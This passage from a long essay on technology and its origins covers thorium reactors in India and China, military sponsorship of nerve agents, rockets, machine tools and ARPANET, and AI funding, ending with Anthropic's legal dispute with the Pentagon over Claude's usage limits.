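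Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, thinks India could have used thorium sooner. India designed an advanced heavy water reactor to burn thorium with plutonium, without waiting for a fleet of breeders. Kakodkar told an interviewer that engineers had tested and reviewed the design and found it ready to build (Business Today, 2026). He said it was not built because "plutonium had competing requirements" and the fast reactors came first. Kakodkar ran the programme, so he is well placed to know but also has reason to defend its engineering. If he is right, India's own plan delayed a thorium reactor in favour of the fast breeder, much as the US AEC had done, although India's aim was to have more thorium power later.

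This delay came from the order in which fuel has to be made, faults in a new machine and the rationing of plutonium, and almost none of it came from the American Navy's head start. A country with a purely civilian nuclear program and the same resources would have met the same obstacles.

### Thorium fuel for existing reactors

A shorter route would be to put thorium into the heavy water reactors India already has. Clean Core Thorium Energy, a company in Chicago, sells a fuel called ANEEL that mixes thorium with uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Some of the thorium turns into uranium-233, which splits inside the reactor without first being extracted at a chemical plant.

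NucNet reports that the company's fuel samples produced more than 45 gigawatt-days of heat per tonne of uranium in a test reactor in Idaho. That is six to seven times the average for natural uranium fuel in heavy water reactors. An operator would therefore need much less fuel and have less spent fuel to store, though enriched fuel costs more to make.

In a study from the state's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), K. P. Singh, Amit Thakur and Anurag Gupta modelled a full reactor core running on this kind of fuel and concluded that it was "far from a 'drop-in'" replacement, according to The Wire. Part of the dispute is over how much the fuel would weaken the reactor's emergency shutdown system. *US firm Clean Core counters BARC's safety concerns over thorium fuel (ANEEL)* (2026), Ease My Prep's digest of an Indian Express report, gives both sides' figures. The study found that the fuel would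 make the system about 26 percent less effective, so engineers would have to redesign it. Clean Core calculates a loss of about 16 percent and says existing margins can cover it. A researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked the journal to withdraw the study, The Wire reports.

Clean Core wants to sell the fuel, and BARC belongs to the department that has spent decades on the three-stage plan, so neither is neutral. A trial in a working reactor would be better evidence than either calculation. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories' *CCTE & CNL Initiate Fabrication of Thorium-Based ANEEL Fuel* (2026) announced an agreement in April to make demonstration bundles, and Kakodkar told ThePrint that the next step should be a trial in India.

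Another objection concerns control. Heavy water reactors freed India from dependence on foreign enrichment plants, and a fuel that needs enriched uranium would bring that dependence back. According to Deccan Herald, one critic wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission to ask whether the American export licence would let the US government oversee how India used the fuel, and perhaps even fuel that India later made from its own thorium.

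Indian researchers have meanwhile worked on the recycling that the full plan needs. BARC (2025) reports reprocessing thorium bundles used in Indian heavy water reactors. This is progress, but at the scale of a research facility.

### China's experimental reactor

The Chinese Academy of Sciences started a molten salt reactor programme in January 2011 with 3 billion yuan (about $444 million) and hoped to own all the resulting intellectual property, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten-salt reactor cleared for start up*. In 1972 Oak Ridge had asked for $350 million over 11 years, when a dollar bought several times as much. China has so far sustained its programme for years on a comparatively modest budget.

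Posch (2025), in *China's TMSR-LF1 Molten Salt Thorium Reactor Begins Live Refueling Operations*, traces China's programme to the Oak Ridge work of the 1960s. If engineers are allowed to publish their work, a technology can survive in those publications after it loses its backers.

The Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics built the experimental reactor, TMSR-LF1, at the edge of the desert in Gansu province. It produces 2 megawatts of heat, a quarter as much as Oak Ridge's experiment. World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel* says construction began in September 2018, while China Daily's *China achieves 1st thorium-to-uranium fuel conversion in molten salt reactor* says 2020. According to World Nuclear News, the reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 11 October 2023. The reactor reached full power in June 2024. In October 2024 the staff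 added thorium, which Oak Ridge's experiment had not used, and on 1 November 2025 the institute announced that some of it had turned into uranium.

The evidence was the intermediate product, protactinium-233, which decays so quickly that thorium in the salt must have absorbed neutrons recently.

This was the world's first conversion of thorium into uranium fuel in a molten salt reactor. China Daily called it the first in any working reactor, but Shippingport had bred fuel from thorium more than forty years earlier.

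The amounts are also small. TMSR-LF1 runs mainly on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, with about 50 kilograms of thorium. World Nuclear News gives its conversion ratio as about 0.1, so it makes one new fissile nucleus for every ten it uses up, compared with about six in an ordinary uranium reactor. In a year at full power, a reactor of this size would consume a little under a kilogram of uranium-235 and make less than 100 grams of new fissile material. The experiment can show that thorium behaves as expected in the salt, but a reactor that runs on thorium will need a much larger core and the chemical plant that Oak Ridge never built.

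The institute plans to finish a demonstration reactor that produces 100 megawatts of heat by 2035. 蕃新聞's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a 10-megawatt research reactor as the intermediate step. The report identifies materials as the most important obstacle, since pipes and vessels must withstand radiation and salt at 600 to 700°C for decades. Chinese researchers say a nickel alloy they have developed corrodes far more slowly, but nobody has tested it for the lifetime of a power station. Oak Ridge faced the same problem when its programme closed.

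The stated purposes are civilian. An official of the institute told China Daily that China's growing nuclear industry relies heavily on imported uranium. The institute also hopes to supply heat for making hydrogen and chemicals. Posch reports that China is also working on a related reactor for commercial container ships.

### Thorium beside the reactors both countries are building

No commercial power station runs on thorium. In August 2026, China's National Energy Administration described TMSR-LF1 as the only operating liquid-fuel molten salt reactor that has been loaded with thorium, according to the Chinese news item *中国商用钠冷快堆CFR1000完成标准设计* from 钛媒体. The Dutch company Thorizon is still testing materials for a 100-megawatt molten salt power station that it plans to start building around 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorizon, TNO launch MSR materials programme* (2026).

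China is building light water reactors much faster than thorium reactors. One at Tianwan was connected to the grid in October 2026, and construction of another began at Taishan in November. A single large light water reactor produces at least 1,500 times as much heat as TMSR-LF1. If the 2035 demonstration reactor converted heat to electricity as efficiently as Oak Ridge expected its breeder to, it would supply about 44 megawatts, less than a twentieth of a large light water reactor's output. Thorium is also behind at least one of China's other alternatives to light water reactors. According to the National Energy Administration's report, engineers have finished the standard design of a sodium-cooled fast reactor that would generate 1,200 megawatts.

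India's figures are more surprising, because light water's share of nuclear capacity is growing there. India has two light water reactors at Tarapur, now rated at 160 megawatts each, and two Russian-designed ones of 1,000 megawatts each at Kudankulam. *India's nuclear journey* (Basu, 2026) lists their dates and sizes. Together they made up about a quarter of the country's nuclear capacity in August 2026, when nine more reactors totalling 7.5 gigawatts were under construction. The government expects growth to come from Indian heavy water reactors of 700 megawatts and imported designs of 1,000 megawatts. If all nine are of those sizes, five must be heavy water reactors and four must be imported light water reactors, which gives light water more than half of the new capacity.

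India is still adding heavy-water reactors. A fourth 700-megawatt unit started up in Rajasthan on 30 November, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026). But although India had built its own industry around heavy-water reactors, it still found it worthwhile to import the world's most common reactor type.

The SHANTI law, which India's parliament passed in December 2025, may strengthen this tendency. It lets private Indian companies build and own nuclear plants, which only state bodies could do before. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (Toppo, 2025) notes that the law also ends the operator's right to recover compensation from a supplier of defective equipment. That removes a risk for foreign manufacturers, most of which sell light water reactors.

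The Press Information Bureau's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI)* (2025) explains that reprocessing used fuel is still reserved for the state. Private money therefore cannot pay for the recycling that Bhabha's plan depends on.

Draft rules published in August 2026 go further and would let India license a foreign design only if a regulator in its home country had approved it and a reactor of that design was already operating somewhere, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*. This is sensible caution for a buyer, but it also means that no foreign company could build its first thorium power station in India. Rules of this kind produce lock-in without anyone intending it, because a new design needs an operating record to get the orders that would give it one.

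State sponsors can break part of that circle. In Cowan's slot machine analogy, China is paying to pull an arm that no utility had reason to try, and India has been paying for seventy years. Neither has yet given its power companies a reason to order a thorium reactor. Their experience shows that removing the original military sponsor and supplying a new motive is not enough to reverse the result within a few decades. It doesn't show whether thorium would have done better with an equal start, because light water or heavy water plants were already for sale when both countries entered the field.

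Lock-in may not be the whole explanation, because thorium is worth the trouble only if uranium becomes scarce. Kakodkar expects that it will. He said in September that the world's uranium could support 550 to 750 gigawatts of reactors that use their fuel once (Keshari, 2026, *Thorium Key To India's Nuclear Future*), while the World Nuclear Association thinks capacity could reach 1,446 gigawatts by 2050. The AEC made a similar forecast, which proved wrong. If Kakodkar is wrong too, buyers will have little reason to switch from light-water reactors, whatever their origins.

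## Other dual-use technologies: nerve agents, machine tools, rockets and the internet

Reactors are a narrow test of the claim because a few governments developed nearly all of them and every design obeys the same physics. Some other technologies had civilian origins and became weapons, while others were first developed for the military and later entered ordinary commercial use.

### Two civilian projects that the German army took over

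Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides, hoping to help fight world hunger. He made the nerve agent tabun by accident on 23 December 1936, according to Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Gerhard Schrader*. IG Farben told the army, which gave him a well-equipped new laboratory at Elberfeld. He discovered a second agent, sarin, there in 1938, according to Oxford University Press (2009). *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* (2017) dates the discovery of tabun to late 1938, which is hard to reconcile with this sequence.

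The civilian origin of nerve agents explains why a chemist was working on such substances, but it did not prevent military use, and within a couple of years the army was deciding what to do with them. Military ownership did not guarantee that they would be used in war either. Germany stockpiled the agents, but Hitler resisted calls to use them against the Allied armies. The main restraint on governments today is a treaty, in force since 1997, that bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors into civilian chemical plants.

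The historian Melvin Kranzberg made a similar point about another insecticide, DDT, in a speech quoted in *On Kranzberg's First Law of Technology*. Western countries banned DDT because it harmed wildlife and they could afford substitutes. India kept it, mainly to control malaria, and Kranzberg credited it with cutting cases there from 100 million a year to 15,000. Different circumstances led India and the Western countries to opposite policies on the same chemical, with the same history.

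The German army also took over rocketry in the 1930s, although some of the inventors resisted. In 1923 Hermann Oberth published a book arguing that rockets could reach orbit, and in 1927 enthusiasts founded a society for space travel. The blogger Dynomight recounts in *Maybe there's a pattern here?* that the members paid for their experiments with dues and donations. One of their rockets climbed more than a kilometre. In 1932, short of money, they gave the army a demonstration. The launch failed, but the army offered them a contract. The society argued about it and refused, so the army hired away some of its best people, starting with Wernher von Braun. The Gestapo closed the society in 1934. By 1944 the army was firing V-2 missiles at London and Antwerp.

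Military money explains the jump from a rocket that climbed a kilometre to one that could hit a city 300 kilometres away, but rockets did not remain only military. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on an R-7, a rocket designed to carry a heavy nuclear warhead between continents. The R-7 was a poor weapon because crews needed hours to prepare it, and the Soviet forces soon preferred missiles that could be kept ready to launch. But its descendants were still carrying people into orbit in the 2020s. Von Braun's team moved from the V-2 to American Army missiles and then to the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon.

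Missiles and space launchers are alike mostly because both must bring a heavy load to a very high speed, whoever pays for them. The customer at the time decided which one was built. Rocketry also shows how much any claim about the context of invention depends on where a historian starts. A historian who starts with Oberth in 1923 will call spaceflight a civilian idea that the army borrowed for a while, while one who starts with the army's contract offer in 1932 will call it a military technology that civilians inherited.

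### The Air Force and the machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. Until the mid-twentieth century, a skilled machinist usually guided the cut. Manufacturers could build special machines to mass-produce a single part, but most parts were made in small batches, and automating those required a machine whose instructions could be changed. In the late 1940s, American engineers found two ways to supply the instructions.

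| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instructions come from | A machinist makes the first part while a tape records the machine's movements | A programmer turns the drawing into a list of numbers that describe the cutter's path |
| What the workshop needs | A recorder and a skilled machinist | Programmers and, for complex shapes, a computer |
| Most complex aircraft parts | Could not make them | Could make them |
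| Early backers | General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms | The Air Force |

In *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, the historian David Noble (2011) argued that numerical control won for reasons that had little to do with what most workshops needed. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had experience with gun controls, did most of the research and demonstrated a machine three years later. Toolmakers had little interest because they lacked experience with electronics, doubted they would earn their money back, and expected any early design to be out of date quickly.

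The Air Force then created the customers itself. In 1955 it changed the terms of a programme for stockpiling machine tools and ordered 105 numerically controlled machines, 63 new and 42 converted. It put them in its contractors' factories and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Public spending on the technology came to at least $62 million. Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, reports that the toolmaking industry spent eight times as much on research and development in 1957 as in 1951. Since the Air Force was paying, toolmakers competed on performance and had no reason to design a cheap machine for ordinary workshops.

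The Air Force then pressed the aircraft industry to standardize on a single programming language, APT, so that any contractor could take over another's work in wartime. APT could direct a cutter along five axes at once, which aircraft parts sometimes required but most other parts did not. It also needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Some aircraft plants already had simpler languages that worked, but managers made them switch to APT because their companies wanted military contracts. Noble thinks APT held back simpler languages for about ten years.

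This is the closest parallel to the naval reactor, since a military customer with unusual needs paid for the early development of one option and civilian buyers inherited it. The Air Force went further than the Navy by also buying the machines for private factories.

Noble's second explanation was that managers wanted control over speed and output, which record-playback left with the machinist. As one General Electric engineer told Noble, "with record-playback the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Machinists had led a bitter strike at the company in 1946. A manager with that motive would have preferred numerical control even if the Air Force had never existed, so this part of the argument is about who bought the technology and has little to do with the context of its invention.

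The design of numerical control made it easier to move decisions about the work from the workshop to the office, but managers still had to choose to move them. Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why machine operators did not write their own programs, even though much of the programming was fairly simple. The managers offered several technical reasons, dropped each one when he questioned it, and finally admitted that they did not want the operators to do it.

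Economic objections to Noble's account start with his concession that record-playback could not make the most complex aircraft parts. It also promised smaller savings than numerical control on the templates and clamps that guide the work. General Electric owned a record-playback system and could have sold it to small workshops if that was profitable. Liebowitz and Margolis would take its failure to do so as a sign that the market was small. Noble would reply that the Air Force's money drew companies to numerical control. Giddings and Lewis, a leading maker of numerically controlled machines, also bought Gisholt and shelved its record-playback system. The argument that owners will develop a good technology that others neglect is weaker when, as in this case, the owner has a stake in a rival technology.

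In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the field, raised a different objection. Kuttner wrote that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that it worked well only under an experienced machinist. Kuttner thought such workshops had about 90 percent of the numerically controlled machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, answered with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of them. That refutes Kuttner's figure, but the same plants had 60 percent of all machine tools, so numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. Prices had fallen, and whatever bias towards big companies the Air Force had built in had largely disappeared in under thirty years.

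Britain, which had no equivalent of the American Air Force's buying programme, provides a comparison. *Continuous Path* (Hamilton, 1997) describes four British projects of the mid-1950s, three at electronics firms and one at a toolmaker. The expected customers never appeared, and the firms abandoned all four. One of the firms, EMI, also made controls that passed the American Air Force's tests and went into machines the Air Force ordered. EMI found enough buyers only where a government was paying, which supports Noble on procurement. But Hamilton blames the conservatism of British toolmakers for the failure and doubts that managers' desire for control did much to direct the technology.

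There is good evidence that the Air Force brought numerical control to market early and made the first versions expensive. The evidence that record-playback would have flourished without the Air Force's involvement is weaker. Cheap electronics would probably have made programming attractive to most workshops by the 1970s anyway.

### ARPANET

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the American defence department, paid for ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. Its first two computers exchanged a message in October 1969. The historian Janet Abbate shows in *Inventing the Internet* (1999) that people often mix up two projects when they say ARPA built the network to survive a nuclear war.

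Both used packet switching, in which computers cut a message into small pieces, send each piece separately and reassemble them at the other end. Paul Baran developed the idea in the early 1960s at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. He did want a network that could survive an attack, but nobody built it. Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, arrived at much the same idea in 1965 because he wanted many people to use a distant computer at once, and he hoped British industry would benefit. ARPA's managers had a third aim, to let the researchers they funded share expensive computers.

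The basic design therefore did not depend on a military purpose, but military money did affect the size of the networks. Davies's group had funds for a network within its own laboratory, while ARPA could connect universities across a continent.

Abbate traces other features to the sponsor. In the 1970s ARPA wanted to link ARPANET to a satellite network and to a radio network for vehicles in the field. Its researchers needed rules that would let very different networks exchange data even when some of them lost packets. They developed TCP/IP, which is still the basis of the internet. Abbate argues that the design favoured survivability, flexibility and performance over low cost and simplicity. David Clark, one of its architects, made a similar point in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). He ranked the designers' goals, with survivability near the top and tracking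 who used what at the bottom, and wrote that designers of a commercial network would have reversed the order.

The academic users made the design process open. Graduate students wrote many of the early rules and circulated them as "Requests for Comments", which anyone on the project could criticise. Users also changed what the network was for. ARPA had intended it for sharing computers, but electronic mail, which nobody had planned, became the most popular service.

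The defence department moved its own sites to a separate network in 1983. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, then paid for the main American network and restricted commercial traffic until private companies took over in 1995. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a European physics laboratory. Someone who knew in 1975 that the military was funding the network might have predicted that it would tolerate failures and accept almost any kind of connection, but could not have predicted online shops, advertising or social media from that fact. Military funding mattered indirectly, because a network that could join any other network was easy for businesses to join, but a sponsor with different aims could have wanted the same feature.

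### How typical are these cases?

The economist Vernon Ruttan argued in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) that military research and purchasing were decisive for several technologies that spread through the whole American economy. His cases were mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and space technology. Ruttan thought most of them would have arrived much later without military demand. His claim is mainly about timing, and the machine tool orders of 1955 fit it well.

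But Ruttan chose technologies that had already succeeded and then looked for military money behind them. Suppose armed forces back 100 technologies, civilians back another 100, and 20 from each group end up in general use. Military backing made no difference to the odds, but a historian who studied only the 20 military successes would find it in every case. The count should also include military projects that produced no civilian industry, such as the nuclear-powered bomber and the Army's early reactors.

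Dynomight's essay has the opposite bias. It collects inventors whose work ended up in wars, such as Richard Gatling, who hoped that his machine gun would shrink armies. Such a list can prove that good intentions are no safeguard, but not how often they fail. Even the essay's chapter on dynamite notes that people used the explosive overwhelmingly for mining and construction. Similarly, the cases of nerve agents, machine tools, rockets and the internet can refute a rule that origin always determines use, but they can't show how often it does.

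Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, avoided much of this problem by starting from the funding and tracing its results. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent more than $9 billion, in 2022 prices, on research by companies and universities. Gross and Sampat collected all 2,254 of its contracts and matched the resulting patents to the full American patent record. They defined a cluster as one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded, then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with high and low shares.

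Before 1940 the two groups followed the same trend. After the war they diverged. A cluster with twice the wartime share had about 20 percent more patents by 1960, and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. (These figures seem to be coefficients from an equation in logarithms, read directly as percentages. In such an equation a coefficient of 0.2 means that doubling the share multiplies patents by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the exact effects may be nearer 15 and 23 percent.)

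This is the best available evidence that a head start from military funding can last after the funding ends. The extra patents came mostly from companies that had held no OSRD contracts, and most did not cite OSRD's inventions. The effect was similar whether clusters later received a lot of government research money or little. Wartime research seems to have gathered people and firms in certain places, which attracted others, as in Arthur's model of increasing returns. In Middlesex County, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell afterwards, but by 1965 they were more than ten times the prewar level.

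OSRD did not choose its projects at random, so some of those fields and places might have grown anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it picked projects for their immediate use in the war, with little thought for later markets, and that the earlier trends matched. The effect also came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, so the money strengthened existing centres rather than creating new ones. Research also moved towards the favoured clusters, so some of their gain may have been other counties' loss. But this shift cannot explain all of the gain, because American patenting in the most heavily funded fields also grew over 50 percent more than British and French patenting did.

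Patents show how much people invented and in which fields, but little about how people later used the inventions, how safe they were or who controlled them. OSRD supported early work on the atomic bomb, the mass production of penicillin and new treatments for malaria, all to help win the same war.

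## Artificial intelligence: who paid for it and what that explains

Unlike most reactor designs, today's AI systems have no identifiable first sponsor, because they combine ideas, chips and money from sources as different as the US Navy and people who bought graphics cards to play computer games.

### Five possible starting points

In July 1958 the Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed it with money from the Office of Naval Research. A perceptron takes a set of numbers, such as the brightness of points in a picture, multiplies each by a weight, and answers 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 if it does not. After a wrong answer it adjusts every weight:

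change in weight = η × (correct answer − given answer) × input

Here η sets the size of the step. If the machine outputs 0 when the correct output is 1, the weights on the active inputs rise, which makes a 1 more likely next time. Modern neural networks have many layers and billions of weights and use a more general rule, but they still learn by adjusting weights to reduce errors.

The defence department also funded the perceptron's critics. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron cannot perform some simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. ARPA, the agency behind ARPANET, supported their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. ARPA, later renamed DARPA, was the main sponsor of American AI research for decades, and most of its AI money went to programs that followed explicit rules.

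In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme that cost about $1 billion. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for planning battles. Much of the work relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. In 1985 the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace. The programme also supported some neural network research, including a network that learned to steer a van, but it focused mainly on the rule-based approach, which today's leading models do not use.

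Graphics chips came from a different market, video games. Drawing a scene in a game requires the same simple calculation for a great many points, so the chips contain many small processors working side by side. Training a neural network involves similar work. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, used two Nvidia gaming cards to train a network called AlexNet. It won an image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Hinton had moved to Canada in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on American military money.

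In 2017, researchers at Google who wanted better machine translation published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Since then, technology companies and investors have paid for most of the development of leading models, usually hoping to sell them.

| Starting point | Who paid | What they wanted | What the claim would then predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | US Navy | Machines that recognise patterns | Mainly military use of neural networks |
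| Strategic Computing, 1983 | DARPA | Vehicles, aids for pilots, battle planning | Rule-based systems that serve the armed forces |
| Graphics chips, 1990s | People who played games | Realistic pictures at a low price | Cheap, general-purpose hardware |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Better translation | Tools for handling text |
| Commercial laboratories | Investors and technology companies | Products to sell | Rapid release to a mass market |

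Each row is a defensible answer to who paid for AI's early development, but their predictions conflict. As with rocketry, someone who already knows how AI turned out can choose the origin that fits. Even the gaming chip has a partly military past, since DARPA supported Jim Clark's work at Stanford University on an early chip for three-dimensional graphics. It makes more sense to take each component separately and ask whether an early choice about it has lasted.

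### The hardware lottery

The clearest candidate for context shaping AI is the influence of chips on which research ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that this can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

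By 1986 researchers had a practical method for training neural networks with several layers, but the processors of the time were too slow for them to find out what large networks could do. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in images from videos. A year later, a group at Stanford needed only three machines with graphics chips to train networks of similar size.

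Hardware can make a design that needs less arithmetic take more chip time. In an invented example, design A needs 100 units of arithmetic and uses half of a chip's capacity, while design B needs 50 units but can use only a tenth of the capacity. A then takes 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 units of chip time and B takes 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500. Better software that let B use a quarter of the capacity would bring it down to 200 as well. But somebody would have to write that software before B had shown any promise, much as somebody has to pay for the first plant in Cowan's model of reactor choice.

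The transformer benefited from the chips available at the time. Earlier language networks usually read a passage one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. During training, a transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, which lets a chip's thousands of small processors work at the same time. Its inventors gave this as a main reason for the design. Speed on existing chips was a real advantage for anyone training a model, so it is hard to say how much of the transformer's success was luck.

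Researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it. It also notes that hardware design tends to follow already dominant ideas. For example, Google began using its own chips for neural networks in 2015, after AlexNet showed that such networks worked.

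### How much is locked in?

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. The paper offers no experimental evidence for this, and text diffusion is an awkward example because most text diffusion models contain a transformer and some run very well on existing chips. In 2025 the company Inception Labs reported that its Mercury models produced more than 1,000 words or parts of words a second on an Nvidia chip.

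A more informative test is whether developers can do without attention, the transformer's step of comparing every word with the others. In 2025 Nvidia's researchers trained the Nemotron-H models with attention in only about 8 percent of their layers. Many of the other layers used Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text. The models were about as accurate as transformers of similar size and produced text up to three times as fast. So developers can move away from pure transformers in stages if they gain by it. However, Mamba's inventors wrote its central calculation to run fast on graphics chips, so switching to Mamba does not require moving away from that hardware.

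Nvidia's software looks harder to switch away from. Since 2007 the company has offered CUDA, a platform for running general calculations that works only on its own chips. Every program written for CUDA, and every engineer who learns it, makes Nvidia's chips more useful to the next buyer. These are the increasing returns of Arthur's model. Very large buyers can still afford to switch, though a university laboratory is much less able to. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them.

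Google's and Nvidia's chips both specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers. This kind of arithmetic may therefore be the most lasting early choice, more so than any one supplier or network design.

AI's adoption of graphics chips and transformers is a weak case of avoidable error by Liebowitz and Margolis's standards. Both gained an early lead and kept improving with experience. But their rivals also kept improving, whereas usually no more plants were built to a reactor design that lost out. Nobody has shown that another chip or architecture would have produced better models with equal development.

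AI companies can also test a new design more cheaply than utilities could, because they can train a small version first. The results may not hold at full size, but each new generation of models is another chance to change designs. Google invested in an alternative and used it profitably, as critics of the lock-in theory expect an owner to do.

None of these leads came from military orders. The early customers for graphics chips mostly bought them to play video games, so even strong lock-in to those chips would support a claim about early customers in general rather than military customers in particular.

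### Civilian models in military systems

AI has been easier to put to new uses than nuclear reactors. French engineers had to redesign much of their plutonium reactor to make electricity economically, but a model that can summarise company reports can also summarise intelligence reports. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 they also had special versions, called Claude Gov.

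In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million. The military also used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

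By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. It objected to mass surveillance because it believed AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address.

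In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would imply that the company was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

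Anthropic refused. On 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department then designated the company under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process, and that the legal definition of a supply chain risk had not been met. The government had at first argued that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that it could not. The court accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but not that it could ban defence contractors from all business with Anthropic,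 including non-military work.

The government replied that this ruling did not settle the other case, because the two designations were separate actions under different laws (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way abroad. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

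The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. Much depends on whether that covers restrictions a supplier has openly announced. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the term's meaning and leaves contractors uncertain. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the other two judges, who formed the majority, stressed how unpredictable AI models are. But the California court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so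 unpredictability alone cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a military that depends on a supplier cannot let that supplier reserve control over lawful operations. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of contractors' military systems, but a much weaker reason for the wider ban that the California court struck down.

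On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 20 November). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

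### What a developer can control

Anthropic's founders set up the company with AI safety in mind, and the company told the California court that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Here the builders' purpose affected what they were willing to sell, but it had much less effect on what the customer could do.

The contract gave Anthropic little control over how the department used Claude. The California court found that Anthropic could not enforce its limits by technical means or directly see the department's use. Anthropic relied on the department's promise, as Canada relied on India's when it supplied the CIRUS reactor.

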